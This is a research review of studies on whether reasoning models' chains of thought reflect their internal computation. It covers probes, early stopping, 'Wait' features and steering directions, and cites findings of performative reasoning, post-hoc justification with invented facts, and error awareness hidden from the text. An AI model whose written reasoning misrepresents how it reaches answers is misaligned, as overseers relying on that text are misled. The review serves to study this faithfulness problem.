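The monitor's instructions may have widened the gap on MMLU, because they told it to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early and to treat a review of the options as neutral. With less cautious instructions, it might have identified the answer sooner.

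Smaller models seemed to need more of their reasoning on MMLU. Average probe accuracy was 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill, 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter version, and 88.0% for the full R1. Small models may have to work out answers that a large model can recall from memory. However, the full model also had different training, and some of the probes for the smaller models failed to train properly.

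The researchers give an example of each kind of reasoning by R1. In one, R1 answers a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigns one option a probability of more than 90% before the trace begins. R1 still writes that it needs to recall the term, then goes through all four options three times, during which the probe's estimate doesn't change.

The other question is what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, given a tuple whose first item is "abcd". The line works in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3. The probe's prediction is at first option B, which follows the Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rises to 90% as the model reviews the choices. At step 38, the model considers the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction move to option C.

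The second example is stronger evidence because the text and the model's internal activity change together. In the first, the probe's reading would also stay flat if the three reviews had properly checked a correct answer, so the flat reading doesn't prove that they did nothing. Scores for decorative steps have the same problem.

### Changes of mind in confident traces

If "Wait" were only part of the performance, it should be as common in confident traces as in uncertain ones. To test this, Boppana and colleagues separated out the R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. This was true of 215 of 522 traces. Gemini then labeled the steps where the model backtracked, had a sudden realization, or reconsidered earlier reasoning:

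| Changes of mind per step | Confident throughout | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

At these rates, a 100-step trace has two changes of mind if the model is confident throughout and four or five if it is not. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with rates of 0.053 and 0.096.

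A twofold difference is much weaker than the claim in the researchers' abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that the confident traces contained about 28% of all steps and about 15% of the changes of mind. The other traces didn't necessarily contain large shifts either, since a single dip from 91% to 89% was enough to put a trace in that group.

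Question difficulty could also produce the difference, since the researchers did not compare confident and less confident traces on the same question.

A more demanding test is whether changes of mind in the text occur near changes in the probe's output. The researchers looked for cases where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20 percentage points from one step to the next, then checked the following ten steps for a change of mind. They also searched in the opposite direction.

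The results were inconsistent. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of windows without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond reconsiderations were less likely after a shift. Changing the window size or threshold also altered the pattern substantially.

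Averaging over every "Wait" to find a fixed delay could hide a real connection, because the "rethink" and "recall" waits that Hwang and colleagues described fall on opposite sides of the jump in answer probability. For now, frequent changes of mind are some evidence that a model is uncertain about a question, but a single "Wait" doesn't reliably mark when its answer changes.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

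A probe can also stop a trace and supply the answer. Goodfire reports the following results, with a 95% confidence threshold for R1:

| Model | Tokens saved on MMLU | Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy kept on MMLU | Accuracy kept on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% | 33.4% | 96.7% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 61.3% | 26.1% | 94.9% | 98.2% |

The accuracy columns give shares of the original accuracy, which makes the losses look small. If a model gets 90% of questions right, keeping 96.7% of that leaves it at 87%, so its errors rise from 10% to 13%. The apparent gain for R1 on GPQA-Diamond is about one question out of 157. The Python example also shows the risk, since a rule that stopped at 90% confidence could have stopped on option B.

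In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate whether an answer already in the trace is right, rather than to predict which answer is coming. They divided traces at phrases such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively", had Gemini grade the answer in each part, and trained the probe on the model's activity at the end of that part.

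They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH transferred well to GSM8K's school math problems (0.83) and less well to the logic puzzles (0.63).

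Zhang and colleagues report that the probe could often predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through each part and 79% at the end. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have scored about as well as the probe's best result. The probe's AUROC is better evidence of a signal, because always predicting "right" would score no better than chance on that measure.

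On MATH, stopping at the first answer with a probe score above 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers did worse, with about 82.5% accuracy at a length where stopping based on the probe gave 87.4%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information efficiently. The token savings alone don't establish that failure because, as Goodfire notes, continuing despite high confidence can make sense if only accuracy matters. Access to the model's internal activity may not help much, since Min and colleagues saved a similar share of tokens using only the text and trial answers, though on different models.

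### Internal features just before "wait"

None of these probes shows what makes a model write "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the activity of R1-Distill-Llama-8B immediately before the word. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that finds features in two models at once, to extract 32,768 features from the reasoning model and its base model.

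The contribution of feature $j$ is the difference it makes to the probability of "wait":

$$m_j=P(\text{wait})-P(\text{wait}\mid f_j=0).$$

If "wait" has a probability of 30% normally and 22% with the feature switched off, the feature contributes 8 percentage points. Switching off every feature separately would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated the contributions with a linear approximation. They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

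The features that made "wait" more likely were mainly active during backtracking, on words such as "wait" and "But". Strengthening them often made the model just repeat "WaitWait". The features that made "wait" less likely were more varied. In a problem about finding three primes that add up to 100, strengthening one of them made the model propose starting over, and strengthening another filled the text with "I don't know". So the activity before "wait" seems to influence both the word itself and the kind of reasoning that follows. However, the researchers tried the full set of 100 features on only this one problem.

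They tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, strengthening each for the first 100 tokens. Three left accuracy between 79% and 84%, close to the original 81%. The fourth, one of those that raised the probability of "wait", lowered accuracy to 61%. All four made the typical response 21–45% longer, but none clearly improved accuracy.

Some apparent reasoning features may just detect words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were more active in reasoning text than in other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the models and data. The criticism applies less directly to the features Troitskii and colleagues found, because they selected features by their effect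 on "wait". But a feature that mainly produces "WaitWait" is probably closer to a word detector than to a mechanism for checking.

### A direction that raises or lowers reflection

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, looked for one overall pattern of activity that precedes reflection. They averaged a model's activity at the token just before "wait", often a full stop, and subtracted its average activity at the same kinds of token when no reflection followed within 100 tokens. The difference is a direction $v$ in the model's activity. They then changed the activity $h$ to

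$$\hat h=h+\alpha\,v\,(h\cdot v),$$

where a positive $\alpha$ encourages reflection and a negative one discourages it. This changed both accuracy and length on MATH-500:

| Model | Unchanged | More reflection | Less reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.1%, 4,755 tokens | 87.4%, 9,458 tokens | 83.2%, 3,716 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.7%, 3,585 tokens | 93.5%, 8,959 tokens | 91.2%, 2,439 tokens |
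| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8%, 1,294 tokens | 56.8%, 2,671 tokens | not reported |

More reflection was worthwhile for Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, because each additional correct answer took only about 11,500 extra tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which already reflected a great deal, each one took about 670,000. Reducing reflection in that model cut its token use by nearly a third but lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points.

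The gains on GPQA-Diamond are harder to interpret. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 14.0% to 18.9%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the gain may come mainly from the model finishing or properly formatting more of its answers.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already had a latent ability to reflect. On its own, it reflected in 0.6% of cases. When they gave it the fine-tuned model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6%. The base model can therefore continue such text with reflection, though it may partly be imitating its style.

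Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* that the base model supplies part of the mechanism. They ran traces by R1-Distill-Llama-8B through its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the base model's activity 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. They subtracted the average activity across the traces from these recordings to get a direction.

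Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activity made the model backtrack more often, but adding it to the base model's activity did not. A direction taken from the reasoning model was very similar and worked about as well. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected an existing pattern to a new behavior. The direction barely resembles the pattern that directly produces the word "wait", so it doesn't simply make that word more likely.

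The researchers tested only one reasoning model and measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm". Adding random noise also made "wait" more common, though less so than adding the chosen direction. Although the direction can influence backtracking, it is a poor guide to when backtracking will happen, because it is active throughout the traces and backtracking sometimes occurs without it.

### A readable signal may not be one the model uses

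The main objection to conclusions based on probes is that a probe can find information that correlates with the answer, but the model might not use that information to produce the answer. Similarly, a car's speedometer predicts how far the car will go in the next minute, but moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the car's speed.

Forced answering partly meets this objection, because it shows the model can turn its early activity into an answer. It doesn't show that the answer at the end of a full trace comes from that early activity, since the model might work out the answer again in the text. Anthropic's analysis of answer thrashing went further than a probe by tracing the written "48" back to an internal feature that contributed to it.

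Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested the objection in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* by changing the signal. Using yes-or-no questions, they trained probes on the model's activity just before the reasoning began, then pushed the activity toward the opposite answer while the model wrote. In five conventional models, this often reversed the answer, much more often than a push of equal size in an unrelated direction. The models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

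The same intervention had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, even on questions about anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer well (AUROC above 0.9). They suspect that reasoning models depend more on the text of the trace. If that also applies to the larger GPT-OSS model that Boppana and colleagues studied, an answer that a probe can read early may not determine the final one. But the failure of one steering method is weak evidence that the model never uses the signal.

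*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge hints in their reasoning. Across four kinds of hint, how well a probe could predict acknowledgment was unrelated to how well steering could change it.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a probe on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B, a conventional model, to separate right from wrong traces, with an AUROC of 0.95. The probe reached 0.79 using only the activity after the first step, whereas a simple classifier based on that step's words reached 0.59. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave wrong traces an average of 4.55 and right ones 4.87.

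Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects errors that its text conceals, but their own example doesn't show that the text conceals them. To calculate a farm's weekly milk production, the model multiplies the daily amount by 30 instead of 7. The probe flags the error, but a reader could also see it in the text. The classifier missed such errors because it worked from word frequencies, not because they were absent from the text.

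The researchers then tried four ways to use the signal to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- Steering the activity away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the trace with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.
- Prompting the models to revise their answers lowered accuracy by 3 points when they always retried, and raised it by 1 point when they retried only wrong answers.
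- Replacing or blending the activity with activity from a correct trace usually lowered accuracy, in one case from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but only the first and last of these tests manipulate the signal. The other two test whether the probe can rank traces and whether revision helps. Blending in activity from another trace can also make the output incoherent, in which case the result is little evidence about the error signal.

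In the last set of tests, however, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more right answers. That is too few to show that the signal is causal, but the result also doesn't support the claim that every intervention failed.

The probe may have partly measured how hard each problem was. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem, and the wrong ones usually received higher error scores. But in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one reasoning model they examined, the difference was reversed and could have been due to chance. They also didn't try the four interventions on that model.

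A probe that predicts the answer well is enough for stopping a trace early, even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe reads. To claim that the model has already settled on its answer and is only performing the rest of its reasoning, we also need evidence that the signal affects the answer. One test would be to push R1's internal activity toward a different option early in an easy MMLU trace, then let the model reason normally. The final choice should often change if the early signal determines it, but the model should usually return to its original choice if it works the answer out again in the text.
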